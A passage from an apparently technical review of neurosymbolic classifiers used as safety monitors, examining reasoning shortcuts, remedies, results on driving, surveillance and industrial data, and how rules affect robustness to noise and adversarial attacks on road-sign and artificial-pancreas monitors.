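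Yes-or-no verdicts also make it harder for safety monitors to learn the right symbols. The overview describes a guarantee by Wang and colleagues for classifiers that read every input with the same network. Suppose all the inputs in an example show the same symbol. If each possible symbol would then give a different verdict, a low error rate on verdicts ensures a low error rate on symbols, whatever the distribution of the training data. Adding two digits meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. A yes-or-no verdict has only two values, so the guarantee cannot cover a monitor that has to recognise ten states. Such a monitor may still learn the right symbols, but only if its recordings contain informative combinations of them.

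### Tests of the remedies

Marconato and colleagues first tested whether training on every combination of symbols prevents shortcuts. They trained classifiers on the parity of three yes-or-no symbols and on the sum of two digits, and kept only runs with nearly perfect verdicts. All classifiers learned a shortcut on the parity task, as did 83 to 100 percent on addition, depending on the method. When the network processed each symbol separately, none learned a shortcut on either task. Swapping the two symbol values works as a shortcut for the parity of two binary digits but not three, because changing all three reverses the parity.

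Separate processing was not enough to prevent misreading when the training data were biased. In the next test, the classifiers again learned to add two digits, but the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could therefore swap even and odd digits and still get the training sums right. The table gives F1 scores for recognising the digits.

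| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some symbol labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and symbol labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the same classifiers scored between 85 and 99 on the sums. A network that guessed the digits at random would score about 10 on them, so scores near zero mean the networks had learned to misread the digits consistently. No single remedy worked reliably, and the semantic loss method scored below 50 even with all three combined.

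Training on two tasks at once worked much better. With three pairs of digits, classifiers that learned only addition scored about 0 on the digits, and those that learned only multiplication scored between 38 and 78. Learning both raised all three methods above 98. The sum and product together determine which two digits a pair contains, but not their order, so some digits also have to appear in more than one pair. For a safety monitor, the second task could be another rule about the same devices, although someone would have to label the recordings for that rule too.

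More recent remedies include tying each symbol to a few labelled examples, which needs fewer labels than marking every frame. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, connect each network output to exactly one logical statement instead of passing on a spread of probabilities. This significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the handwritten-digit tasks, but the result may not carry over to street scenes. The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten kinds of remedy. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including symbol labels, and none removed all the shortcuts.

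Replacing written rules with a neural module doesn't avoid the problem either, because the network can learn wrong symbols, a wrong rule, or both, and still give correct verdicts. The overview calls these *joint reasoning shortcuts* and notes that they can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Symbol labels help less against them, because a network with the right symbols can still learn the wrong rule.

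### Making the classifier signal its doubt

If the available data don't determine what a symbol means, the classifier can at least report low confidence in it. BEARS does this by training an ensemble, usually of five to ten perception modules, with a penalty that pushes them towards different readings. Each module still has to get the verdicts right. One may read pedestrians as red lights and another may read red lights as pedestrians, but all have to agree on green lights if the rules determine how those are read. Averaging the modules then gives high confidence in "green light" and low confidence in "pedestrian" and "red light".

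The overview reports that BEARS identifies doubtful symbols significantly better than other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. It also helps developers decide which symbols to label first. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single model that can represent how symbols depend on one another, and it matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in reading symbols in unfamiliar conditions. Neither method corrects a shortcut by itself, and agreement among the modules doesn't prove that a reading is correct, since they may all have learned the same wrong one.

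### Do pre-trained vision models help?

A model trained on millions of captioned pictures already connects the word "pedestrian" with images of pedestrians, so it should be less likely to swap "pedestrian" with "red light" than a network that starts from random values. Further training on verdicts alone could weaken this connection, because the verdicts don't penalise a swap.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces rsbench, which researchers can use to test classifiers in conditions that differ from training. It includes SDD-OIA, a version of BDD-OIA with computer-generated traffic scenes. The generator picks an action, then a set of symbols that leads to it, and then draws the scene, so researchers control which combinations appear in training. One test uses the ambulance that may pass red lights.

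*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) used SDD-OIA to study vision-language models, which process images and text together. Fine-tuning these models directly on the driving task did not teach them the rules well, but it helped them recognise objects in unfamiliar scenes. This favours using a fine-tuned model to identify the symbols and written rules to reach the verdict.

Pre-training reduces the risk but does not remove it. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which pre-trained models failed to identify basic visual concepts. They also describe *symbol hallucinations*, which can occur when a language model is asked for both the symbols and a program to process them. The model produces symbols that do not match the input but still lead to accurate answers. It is still unclear whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

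### What an inspector can rely on

A shortcut may do no harm if the classifier only has to give verdicts under the conditions and rules it was trained on. But safety engineers usually also want to explain an alarm, reuse the perception module when a rule changes, and prove in advance that certain failures cannot happen, all of which depend on the symbols being correct.

Bembenek and Murray illustrate the problem with a program that adds two non-negative handwritten digits after a network reads them. An engineer can prove that the sum is never smaller than either digit, but this guarantee applies to the handwritten digits only if the network reads them correctly. Otherwise, it applies only to the digits the network outputs. Similarly, a proof that the two-device automaton never misses an unanswered alarm covers only the alarms that the perception module reports.

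Inspecting only the reasoning steps can mislead. A trace that goes from "red light" to "stop" looks correct even if the frame shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The inspector also has to compare the symbols with the original image or sound.

Some checks can be run before training, though they don't show what a particular network has learned. The rsbench tool *countrss* estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, assuming the network reads each part of the input separately. The method in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* can certify that a set of constraints allows only the intended reading.

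To check whether a classifier reads symbols correctly, developers need some inputs with symbol labels, even if they trained it on verdicts alone. A handful of examples will reveal a complete swap of two symbols, but rarer confusions take more. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate for one symbol is below 1 percent, a developer needs about 300 labelled examples of that symbol, all classified correctly. The sample should also include the symbol in different combinations, because a network that reads the whole frame at once may recognise a pedestrian alone but not one beside a red light.

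## How much of the benefit survives safety properties and real recordings?

The LTLZinc rules do not come from real safety requirements. Lorello and colleagues' spectrogram study is closer to practice. It keeps LTLZinc and the chain of four modules, but replaces the digits with city sounds and takes three temporal rules from well-known patterns for specifying critical systems.

At each step, the classifier receives three spectrograms, X, Y and Z, each of which stands for a number from 0 to 9. There are four constraints:

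- *p*: Z is the last digit of X + Y.
- *q*: all three numbers differ.
- *r*: the numbers rise from X to Z, or fall from X to Z.
- *s*: Y equals exactly one of the other two.

The rule "immediate failure", □(*r* → □¬*p*), means that once *r* has held, *p* must never hold again. "Liveness", □(*p* → ◇*s*), has the same shape as the two-device rule: every *p* needs an *s* at the same step or later. "Real-time response" is the hardest:

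□((*q* ∧ ○◇*r*) → (*p* → (¬*r* U (*s* ∧ ¬*r*))) U *r*).

The rule requires every *p* between a *q* and the next *r* to have an *s* before that *r*. Despite its name, the rule contains no clock time, and its deadline is the event *r*.

Each task has 1,000 sequences of 10 to 25 steps, with 800 for training and 100 for the final test. The classifier with rules uses ProbLog for the constraints and an automaton for the temporal rule, while the other classifier uses small neural networks for both. Both use the same type of perception module and have labels at every stage. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for the verdicts.

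| Rule | Classifier | Symbols | Constraints | Automaton states | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure | With rules | 78 | 87 | 63 | 63 ± 5 |
| | Neural | 80 | 86 | 57 | 50 ± 0 |
| Liveness | With rules | 80 | 83 | 69 | 71 ± 1 |
| | Neural | 76 | 72 | 64 | 59 ± 2 |
| Real-time response | With rules | 80 | 85 | 48 | 52 ± 7 |
| | Neural | 76 | 76 | 35 | 50 ± 0 |

Lorello and colleagues conclude that the rules bring a significant improvement on every task. The verdicts on the third task don't support this, because the 2-point lead is well within the variation between runs. The leads of 13 and 12 points on the other two tasks are borderline, since the 95 percent margin of error with 100 test sequences is 13 to 14 points.

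The neural classifier may also have had too little training, as in the first LTLZinc comparison. Training lasted at most seven epochs, and the classifier performed best in the fifth or sixth.

The classifier with rules had a different problem. It peaked after two epochs on liveness and three on real-time response, and Lorello and colleagues report severe *overfitting* in the temporal module, which kept improving on the training sequences but not on new ones. This is odd because the automaton is a written rule with almost nothing to memorise. The perception module probably fits the training sounds too closely, and the automaton magnifies the resulting gap in accuracy between training sounds and new ones. Under "immediate failure", a sequence of 17 steps involves 34 constraint judgments. If 87 percent are right and the errors are independent, fewer than one sequence in a hundred has all 34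 right. Many errors don't matter, but one false *p* after an *r* is enough to permanently reject a compliant sequence.

The rules probably still help with standard safety properties, but neither classifier is close to being a usable monitor. The recordings are not from a safety-critical system, and only the form of the temporal rules is realistic.

### Driving video

*ROAD-R* consists of 22 real driving videos of about eight minutes each, with 41 possible labels for every detected object. Its 243 rules are all relational constraints, and 214 of them forbid two labels from occurring together. Two others require every object to have a type and every object except a traffic light to have a location. The rest mostly link actions to types, for instance "whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules that road users can break, such as "pedestrians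 should cross at crossings", so the dataset tests whether rules improve perception, not whether a classifier can detect dangerous behaviour.

Over 90 percent of predictions broke a constraint, but many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, the two minimum requirements, and most predictions broke about two. The share of faulty predictions also rose to 99 percent as the team raised the confidence a label needed to count. Contradictions did occur, as all six detectors reported some traffic lights as both red and green.

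Giunchiglia and colleagues tried a fuzzy penalty during training, a correction of the finished output, and both together. The simplest correction changes as few labels as possible until all constraints hold. A better one uses the detector's reliability on each label and its confidence in the case at hand, so it tends to change the doubtful labels. The scores below are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over the six detectors from the published results. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently.

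| Method | Score | Change | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57 | | over 90 percent of predictions |
| Penalty (Łukasiewicz) | 30.25 | +0.69 | hardly fewer |
| Correction, fewest changes | 29.30 | −0.26 | none |
| Correction, weighted by reliability | 29.64 | +0.07 | none |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | +0.79 | none |

The penalty made the detectors slightly more accurate, but they still broke the rules. The correction enforced the rules with no noticeable gain in accuracy. On the Warcraft maps, almost all of the accuracy gain came from the output layer. One difference is that a single wrong cell makes a Warcraft route worthless, whereas one wrong label out of 41 leaves a road user's labels mostly correct. The detectors' small gains may be slightly inflated, because the table uses the best of three penalty weights and nine confidence thresholds.

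The rules help more when there are fewer labelled videos. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) trained one of these detectors on different fractions of the *ROAD-R* labels.

| Share of labels used | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel penalty | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
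| Łukasiewicz penalty | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product penalty | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

With a fifth of the labels, the Gödel penalty raised the detector's score by almost 4 points, close to its score without rules on half of the labels. With all labels, the effect ranged from −1.23 to +1.03 points. Differences of about a point are hard to interpret, since the detector without rules did slightly worse with all labels than with 75 percent of them. The penalty can also use unlabelled video, because checking a rule requires no label. With 10 percent of the labels, the gain rose from 1.85 to as much as 2.75 points when Stoian and colleagues added as much unlabelled video as labelled video.

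A much larger successor, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), covers four American cities and has 251 constraints. With full labels, the effects were again small and mixed. The Gödel penalty raised the test score for locations from 15.72 to 16.89 but lowered the score for actions from 16.00 to 15.66. It also made training about 2.75 times slower.

*ROAD-Waymo* tests how well detectors transfer between countries, where constraints could matter more, but that experiment used no constraints. A detector trained only on the original British videos scored 5.25 for road users in the American videos, compared with 15.42 for a detector trained on American data. A traffic light cannot be red and green at once in either country, so the constraints still apply where the training data no longer fit.

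### Surveillance video

The real-data test of NeSyA uses CAVIAR, a collection of surveillance videos. For each frame, the classifier decides whether two people are meeting, moving together or doing neither. NeSyA's perception module classifies each person as walking, running, active or inactive, and a three-state automaton derives the event. Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with an LSTM recurrent network and a transformer that use the same type of image network. All three receive cropped images of the two people and a signal for whether they are close together, so none of them has to do the difficult work of finding and tracking people.

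There are only eight training videos and three test videos. The table shows the average F1 score over the three events, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ten runs at each learning rate.

| Classifier | Parameters | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyA | 0.26 million | 0.60 ± 0.18 | 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.81 ± 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.40 million | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.35 ± 0.19 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
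| Transformer | 2.66 million | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |

NeSyA generalised better at the middle rate, scoring 0.87 on the training videos and 0.85 on the test videos, while the transformer dropped from 1.00 to 0.68. But when each classifier is run at its best rate, NeSyA is only 0.07 ahead of the transformer, which is less than the standard error of the difference between two averages of ten runs (about 0.08). Its lead over the LSTM is clearer. Both neural models did best at the edge of the range, so a wider search might have improved them. There were too few videos for a validation set, so the best rates were chosen using the test videos.

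The test's labels also favour the rules. CAVIAR comes with human labels for the events, but these differ from the automaton's output on when some events start and end. Manginas and colleagues therefore replaced them with labels that the automaton computed from the human-labelled activities. A classifier that identifies the activities correctly and applies the automaton always matches these labels, but it would not always match the human ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with the human labels.

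### Trucks, luggage and process plants

In *Neuro-LENS*, Murtas, Boeva and Tsiporkova use knowledge that is incomplete from the start. One of their tests predicts failures of an engine component in more than 23,000 Scania trucks. Sensors record how each truck is running, and a separate list gives eight technical features, such as the engine type. A program uses past failures to find which combinations of features go with breakdowns, and turns them into a risk score for each truck. This knowledge comes from data rather than from an engineer, and it is not enough on its own to decide any case.

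In a properly matched comparison, an LSTM then predicted failures from the sensor data with and without the score. The score made no measurable difference in recognising healthy trucks. The version that learned how much weight to give the score did slightly better than the others on imminent failures.

In a second comparison, a combined classifier with a logical rule reached 93.3 percent accuracy, while neural models from an earlier paper had reached between 77.6 and 88.2 percent. All of these scores are lower than the 97.3 percent a program would get by never predicting a failure, because 97.3 percent of the trucks in the validation set are healthy.

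The other test is to detect abandoned luggage in pictures from public places. Two pre-trained vision models find the people and bags and estimate their distances, and rules derived from the training images are then used to classify the picture. If no rule applies, the classifier leaves the image undecided. Murtas and colleagues report no misclassified images and a perfect F1 score on two datasets, compared with 0.89 and 0.86 for a decision tree, but the classifier left half of the abandoned bags undecided in the first dataset and 23 percent in the second. If these count as missed, its F1 scores fall to about 0.67 and 0.87. The decision tree had learned the same rule for abandoned bags, a minimum distance to the nearest person. Leaving images undecided can be very useful in a monitor if a person reviews them, but the comparison should account for that extra work.

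Other industrial results are mixed. Murtas and colleagues describe a study of gearbox faults in which logical rules improved on purely neural models, and a study of traffic forecasting in which the purely neural model was the most accurate. *On Neuro-Symbolic AI for Abnormal Event Detection in Process Safety* (Amblard, Russo and Sin, 2025) surveys four systems that detect anomalies in embedded devices, power grids, cars and bearings, but gives no accuracy comparisons with neural models. The power-grid system applies its written rules only when the neural network is unsure, so the rules cannot catch a confident mistake. For chemical plants, Amblard and colleagues offer a research plan but no results. They warn that past process data are hard to find and may be incomplete or wrong.

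### What changes outside the laboratory

The controlled tests use complete and correct rules, labels at every stage, cleanly separated steps, few symbols, small networks and balanced classes. Real systems rarely meet all of these conditions, and dropping one can strengthen or weaken the case for using rules.

Rules help the verdict more when the intermediate labels are removed, as *Time to Reason* showed on long sequences, but removing them also raises the risk of reasoning shortcuts.

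More data and larger networks make rules less valuable. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated random constraints on yes-or-no outputs and data that always satisfy them. The tasks contain no sequences. The baseline is a network that predicts each output separately. The first method in the table uses a solver to replace the baseline's predictions with the nearest permitted output. The second adds a layer that enforces the constraints during both training and prediction. The third is a neural model that is not given the constraints but predicts the outputs one at a time, taking earlier ones into account. The table shows each method's gain over the baseline, in percentage points of completely correct outputs.

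| Training examples | Correction by solver | Layer with constraints | Sequential model without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.3 | +0.8 | +8.4 |
| 400 | +6.1 | 0.0 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 | −0.6 | +6.1 |
| 16,000 | +1.7 | −1.3 | +3.9 |

The model without rules did better at every dataset size, although its lead at 80 examples is uncertain. It also learned to satisfy the constraints almost completely. In a related test with equally strict constraints, it violated them in 1.1 percent of cases, compared with 10.5 percent for the baseline. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to rules may therefore come from comparing them with a network that doesn't model how its outputs depend on each other. However, the sequential model doesn't guarantee that its outputs satisfy the constraints, and a developer who needs that guarantee could still add the solver at the end.

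The solver's nearest-output correction helped here but lowered the scores on *ROAD-R*. One reason may be that the generator can use the same correction to produce its data, so the true answer is sometimes exactly what the solver would output, whereas real labels have no connection to the solver.

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a neural baseline when only a yes-or-no answer was labelled. They found that DeepProbLog did better if the networks were small and the constraints were neither very loose nor very strict. With deeper networks, the two performed about equally well. This fits the CAVIAR results, where a transformer with ten times as many parameters as NeSyA performed nearly as well.

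More symbols mainly increase the memory required. For a driving video, a standard fuzzy penalty might check 55,000 candidate boxes in each of ten frames against 200 constraints over 50 labels. At four bytes per number, one table of these values takes 22 gigabytes, and training needs about five such tables. Stoian and colleagues avoided this by storing only the labels that each constraint mentions, which kept memory use below 25 gigabytes. On the same hardware, an ordinary implementation could handle at most 40 of the 243 constraints.

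The studies provide less evidence about recordings that don't divide cleanly into time steps, such as those in CAVIAR, where event boundaries are disputed. The sampling rate also matters. If an engineer doubles it, "next" in a rule refers to a moment half as far away, while "eventually" keeps its meaning. Rules that count steps therefore have to change when the sampling rate does.

The practical value of these results depends heavily on how common breaches are. The classifier with rules got 71 percent of the liveness verdicts right. Suppose it is right equally often on compliant recordings and breaches, and that one recording in a hundred is a breach. Among 10,000 recordings, it would catch 71 of 100 breaches and raise 2,871 false alarms, so about one alarm in 41 would be real.

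### Missing and wrong rules

The effect of a gap in the rules depends on how the classifier uses them. If they only exclude impossible readings, as do the 243 constraints in *ROAD-R*, which Giunchiglia and colleagues don't regard as complete, a missing rule leaves some errors uncorrected, but the others still help. If the rules provide an extra input, as with the trucks, the network can learn to ignore them where they are useless. But if the rules compute the verdict, as in NeSyA, a missing exception produces wrong verdicts however good the perception module is.

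Suppose the two-device system has a second relief valve, so that B's state 8 also answers an alarm, but the engineer left this out of the rule. State 8 answers the alarm in 10 percent of the compliant recordings. With a fixed perception module that reads every state correctly, the classifier wrongly flags exactly those recordings as non-compliant. An engineer who investigates them will soon find the mistake in the rule.

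If the perception module trains on the verdicts, it can eliminate these errors by misreading state 8 as state 7. Verdict accuracy then reaches 100 percent, and the faulty rule is much harder to discover. This misreading resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the correct reading does not fit the training labels, so training pushes the network away from it.

Some mistakes in the rule stay visible because the perception module can't compensate for them. Suppose B has to respond within five steps, but the written rule has no deadline. Recordings with a late response are then labelled "violation", but the automaton accepts them. A perception module that reads each step separately can't tell a late state 7 from a prompt one, so the classifier misses these violations. Training may also make the network less sure of state 7 in general.

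*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* provides evidence that trained networks do distort their readings of the input to fit an imperfect program. One of its tasks is to infer how two people in a short text are related. In one example, a prompted language model extracted the family relations correctly, but the program lacked what it needed to derive the answer. The network trained with Scallop produced a false relation, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, from which the program derived the right answer.

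The same paper examined cases in which the trained system was right and the prompted one wrong. The trained system's symbols were correct in none of these cases for family relations, 14 percent for questions about pictures of simple objects, and 16 percent for leaves. The leaf program identifies a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture, which the picture doesn't always show. People who judged the leaves disagreed with the trained network about the edge in 59 percent of cases and about the shape in 60 percent, and they hardly agreed with each other about texture. These cases were selected, so the percentages don't describe the network's readings overall, but they show that higher accuracy on the final answer can come from worse symbols.

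When a rule and the data conflict, the error may be in the data. *ROAD-Waymo* kept the constraint against moving towards and away at once, which *ROAD-R* had dropped, and corrected the labels instead. It checked the annotations against all the constraints, sent every violation back to the annotators, and repeated this four times until none remained, which corrected the annotations of 6,276 tracked objects. Correcting labels may be the most useful result of the rules in these driving datasets, since the accuracy gains during training were modest. But the procedure relies on people to decide each conflict. If they had assumed that the rules were always right, a wrong rule would have damaged the labels.

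The evidence on faulty rules is still indirect. A direct experiment would remove or alter one rule at a time and count the additional missed breaches and false alarms, once with the perception module fixed and once with it trained.

### Large models as perception modules and rule writers

A perception module that doesn't train on the verdicts can't adapt to a faulty rule, which is one argument for using a large pre-trained model as that module. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning* compared networks trained together with a program to large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that were only prompted to name the symbols. None of the five tasks was about safety. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best system of each kind.

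| Task | Better approach | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | trained | 11 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | trained | 25 |
| Leaf species | trained | 31 |
| Family relations in a text | prompted | 39 |
| Questions about pictures of simple objects | prompted | 15 |

The prompted models did better on ordinary language and objects, and worse on handwriting and leaves. Some of the trained systems' advantage came from learning the quirks of a dataset. For example, one digit looked like a 1 but was labeled 2, and the trained network called it a 2. The prompted models improved with size, and the ones tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so the gaps on handwriting and leaves have probably narrowed since. The luggage classifier also needed its pre-trained models to recognize ordinary objects. None of the five tasks involves inputs as unusual as the sounds of one particular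 machine.

The 2026 tests on computer-generated traffic scenes favoured using a large model to identify the symbols and written rules to reach the verdict. Language models can write those rules too. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* describes a system in which a language model turns a multiple-choice question into constraints and a symbolic program works out the answer. Other systems similarly translate logic or planning problems for a solver. These systems write new constraints for every problem, so a mistake affects one answer, whereas a safety monitor applies the same rule to every recording, so a mistake in the rule would recur each time the situation arises. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning* treats finding the right symbols and program automatically as the main unsolved problem.

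A model might make subtle mistakes, such as copying □◇φ from a textbook on infinite sequences, although the formula means something different on a finite recording. An engineer can catch such an error without reading the formula by running its automaton on a few short symbol sequences whose correct verdicts are known.

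## Do rules protect a classifier against noise and attack?

Microphones and cameras pick up noise, and an attacker can alter an input on purpose, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. Some changes that a person would hardly notice make a neural network fail. Rules can help keep the verdict correct, the symbols correct, or the output consistent with the rules. A classifier can keep one of these properties and lose the others, and most tests measure only one.

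### One stop sign and two detectors

Suppose a car has one network that detects stop signs and another that detects octagons, and a rule says that every stop sign is an octagon. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, give such a rule a weight *w* instead of enforcing it strictly. Combinations of symbols that obey the rule count e^*w* times as much as combinations that break it. If the stop detector gives a probability *s* and the octagon detector gives 0, the corrected probability of a stop sign is

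*s* / ( *s* + (1 − *s*) × e^*w* ).

In their example, an attacker alters a speed-limit sign so that the stop detector gives a probability of 0.9, but the octagon detector still works. With *w* = 3, the corrected probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20.1) = 0.31, and the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker would have to fool both detectors with the same change to the image. The table also covers two other attacks and a weaker rule.

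| Real sign | Fooled detector | Stop detector | Octagon detector | Corrected, *w* = 1.5 | Corrected, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | stop | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 (wrong) | 0.31 (right) |
| Speed limit | both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 (wrong) | 0.90 (wrong) |
| Stop | octagon | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 (right) | 0.31 (wrong) |

The real stop sign and the speed-limit sign with one fooled detector produce the same numbers, so no value of *w* classifies both correctly. A strong rule blocks the attack on the speed-limit sign but lets an attacker hide a real stop sign by fooling only the octagon detector. If the attacker fools both detectors, the output fully satisfies the rule even though the verdict and both symbols are wrong.

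Temporal rules also let an attacker choose which point in a sequence to alter. In the two-device example, an attacker only has to make B's last sound resemble state 7 for the automaton to accept any recording, because that one reading counts as the response to every open alarm.

### Monitors for an artificial pancreas

*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tests how rules affect a safety-critical sequence classifier that monitors an artificial pancreas. The artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. The monitor reads the glucose level, the insulin still active in the body and the controller's commands. It classifies a command as unsafe if it predicts a hazard within a set time.

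The team wrote twelve safety rules. One flags any command to stop insulin while glucose is above its target. When glucose is below 70, another flags any command except stopping insulin. The rules are written in signal temporal logic but describe only current values and trends, without operators such as "always" or "eventually". The study therefore tests rules that each apply to a single moment, although its data are sequences.

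The rules enter only through a penalty during training:

loss = ordinary loss + *w* × | prediction − rule verdict |,

where the rule verdict is 1 if any of the twelve rules flags the command and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM recurrent network, each with and without the penalty. The data came from 8,800 simulated runs on each of two patient simulators.

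They then disturbed the inputs in two ways. They added random noise to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation up to that of the data. They also used the *fast gradient sign method*, which calculates how each input affects the loss and shifts every input by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. In one example, this method changed a monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93 percent confidence to "safe" with almost 100 percent.

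The main measure was

robustness error = samples whose verdict changes / all samples.

The penalty reduced this error by up to 22.2 percent on average under random noise and up to 54.2 percent under the gradient attack. These reductions are relative, so if an attack changed 40 of 100 verdicts without the penalty, a 54.2 percent reduction would leave about 18 changed.

Robustness error measures whether the verdict is stable, not whether it is right. A monitor that calls every command safe has a robustness error of zero. The F1 scores on undisturbed data, from 0 to 1, show what the penalty cost:

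| Simulator | Rules alone | Feed-forward | Feed-forward with penalty | LSTM | LSTM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| T1DS2013 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. That is true of the feed-forward network, but the LSTM lost 0.07 and 0.05. One likely reason is that the penalty pulls the LSTM towards the rules' predictions, which are much less accurate than its own. Under the gradient attack, the LSTM with the penalty had the highest F1 score on both simulators, so the drop may be acceptable where attacks are likely.

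The gradient attack takes only one step, and the team tested no stronger one. Some defences that stop a single-step attack fail when the attacker repeats the step many times. The team also tested attacks designed on a substitute network, which do not need the monitor's gradients. The penalty cut the robustness error from these attacks by more than 90%. This makes it less likely that the penalty merely hid the useful gradients, but the substitute attacks were weaker to begin with, changing about half as many of the ordinary LSTM's verdicts as the direct attack did.

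The experiment doesn't test whether symbol recognition is robust, because the glucose readings arrive as numbers and no network has to recognise them. The team also didn't report how often the verdicts under disturbance broke the safety rules.

*KnowSafe* (2023), a later design for artificial pancreas systems, is also designed to correct hazards. It predicts the system's next states, and a large gap between the predictions and the sensor readings can reveal tampering. The paper cites the earlier robustness result but acknowledges that any disturbance to the sensor data could still affect its safety engine.

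### Road signs with extra detectors

The earlier evidence comes from single images. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduces KEMLP, a road-sign classifier. Its main network identifies the sign, and extra detectors identify features such as its shape and content. The rules cover both the features a sign must have ("a stop sign is an octagon") and the features that are enough to identify it. Each detector has a learned weight, and the system chooses the sign with the highest resulting probability.

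The test used 3,888 images of 12 types of German road signs. The table gives the percentage of signs classified correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by a limited amount, on a scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial training* means training a network on attacked images, here with pixel changes of up to 8.

| Largest change per pixel | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.4 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
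| Ordinary network in KEMLP | 98.3 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 26.1 |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.7 | 84.2 | 71.8 | 43.2 | 13.0 |
| Adversarially trained network in KEMLP | 96.8 | 92.1 | 81.6 | 59.2 | 30.6 |

The rules and extra detectors helped about as much as adversarial training at moderate strengths, and combining the two worked best. KEMLP also helped with disturbances that weren't designed as attacks. On images with lowered contrast, it raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 57.6 to 72.4 percent.

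The gain was largest for physical attacks on stop signs, where accuracy rose from 5 to 87.5 percent. All the percentages in that test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests it used only about 40 images. A network trained specifically against such attacks reached 90 percent on its own and 100 percent with KEMLP.

In these attacks, the attacker had full access to the main network and optimised the image changes to fool only that network. The extra detectors received the same altered images. Gürel and colleagues also trained a copy of the whole system, used it to design attacks, and report improvements against those too. But they did not test an attack with full access to every part, which is the attack the system most needs to withstand.

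Their theory has the same gap. They assume that the detectors make independent errors once the true sign is known, and that the main network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. With *n* detectors for each of the two kinds of rule, the overall accuracy is then at least

1 − exp( −2*n*(α − ε)² ),

where α is how often a detector correctly supports the right answer and ε is how often it wrongly supports the other one. With ten detectors of each kind, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 99.3 percent. An attacker who knows all the detectors, however, can search for one change that fools many of them together, and their errors are then no longer independent.

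### Guarantees against every small change

Testing can only show that particular attacks fail. A *certificate* guarantees that no change up to a given size will alter the output, however the attacker chooses it. Several systems that combine detectors and rules in a similar way come with certificates, mostly obtained by *randomized smoothing*. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer is safe within a distance of

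*R* = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a distance of 2 requires the winning answer to have about 97.7 percent and the runner-up about 2.3. The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, certified a set of 25 detectors for monkeys, apes and lemurs. The rules include that every gorilla is a great ape and that no animal is both a monkey and a lemur. The table gives the percentage of predictions that the method proved correct and stable under changes of up to 0.25.

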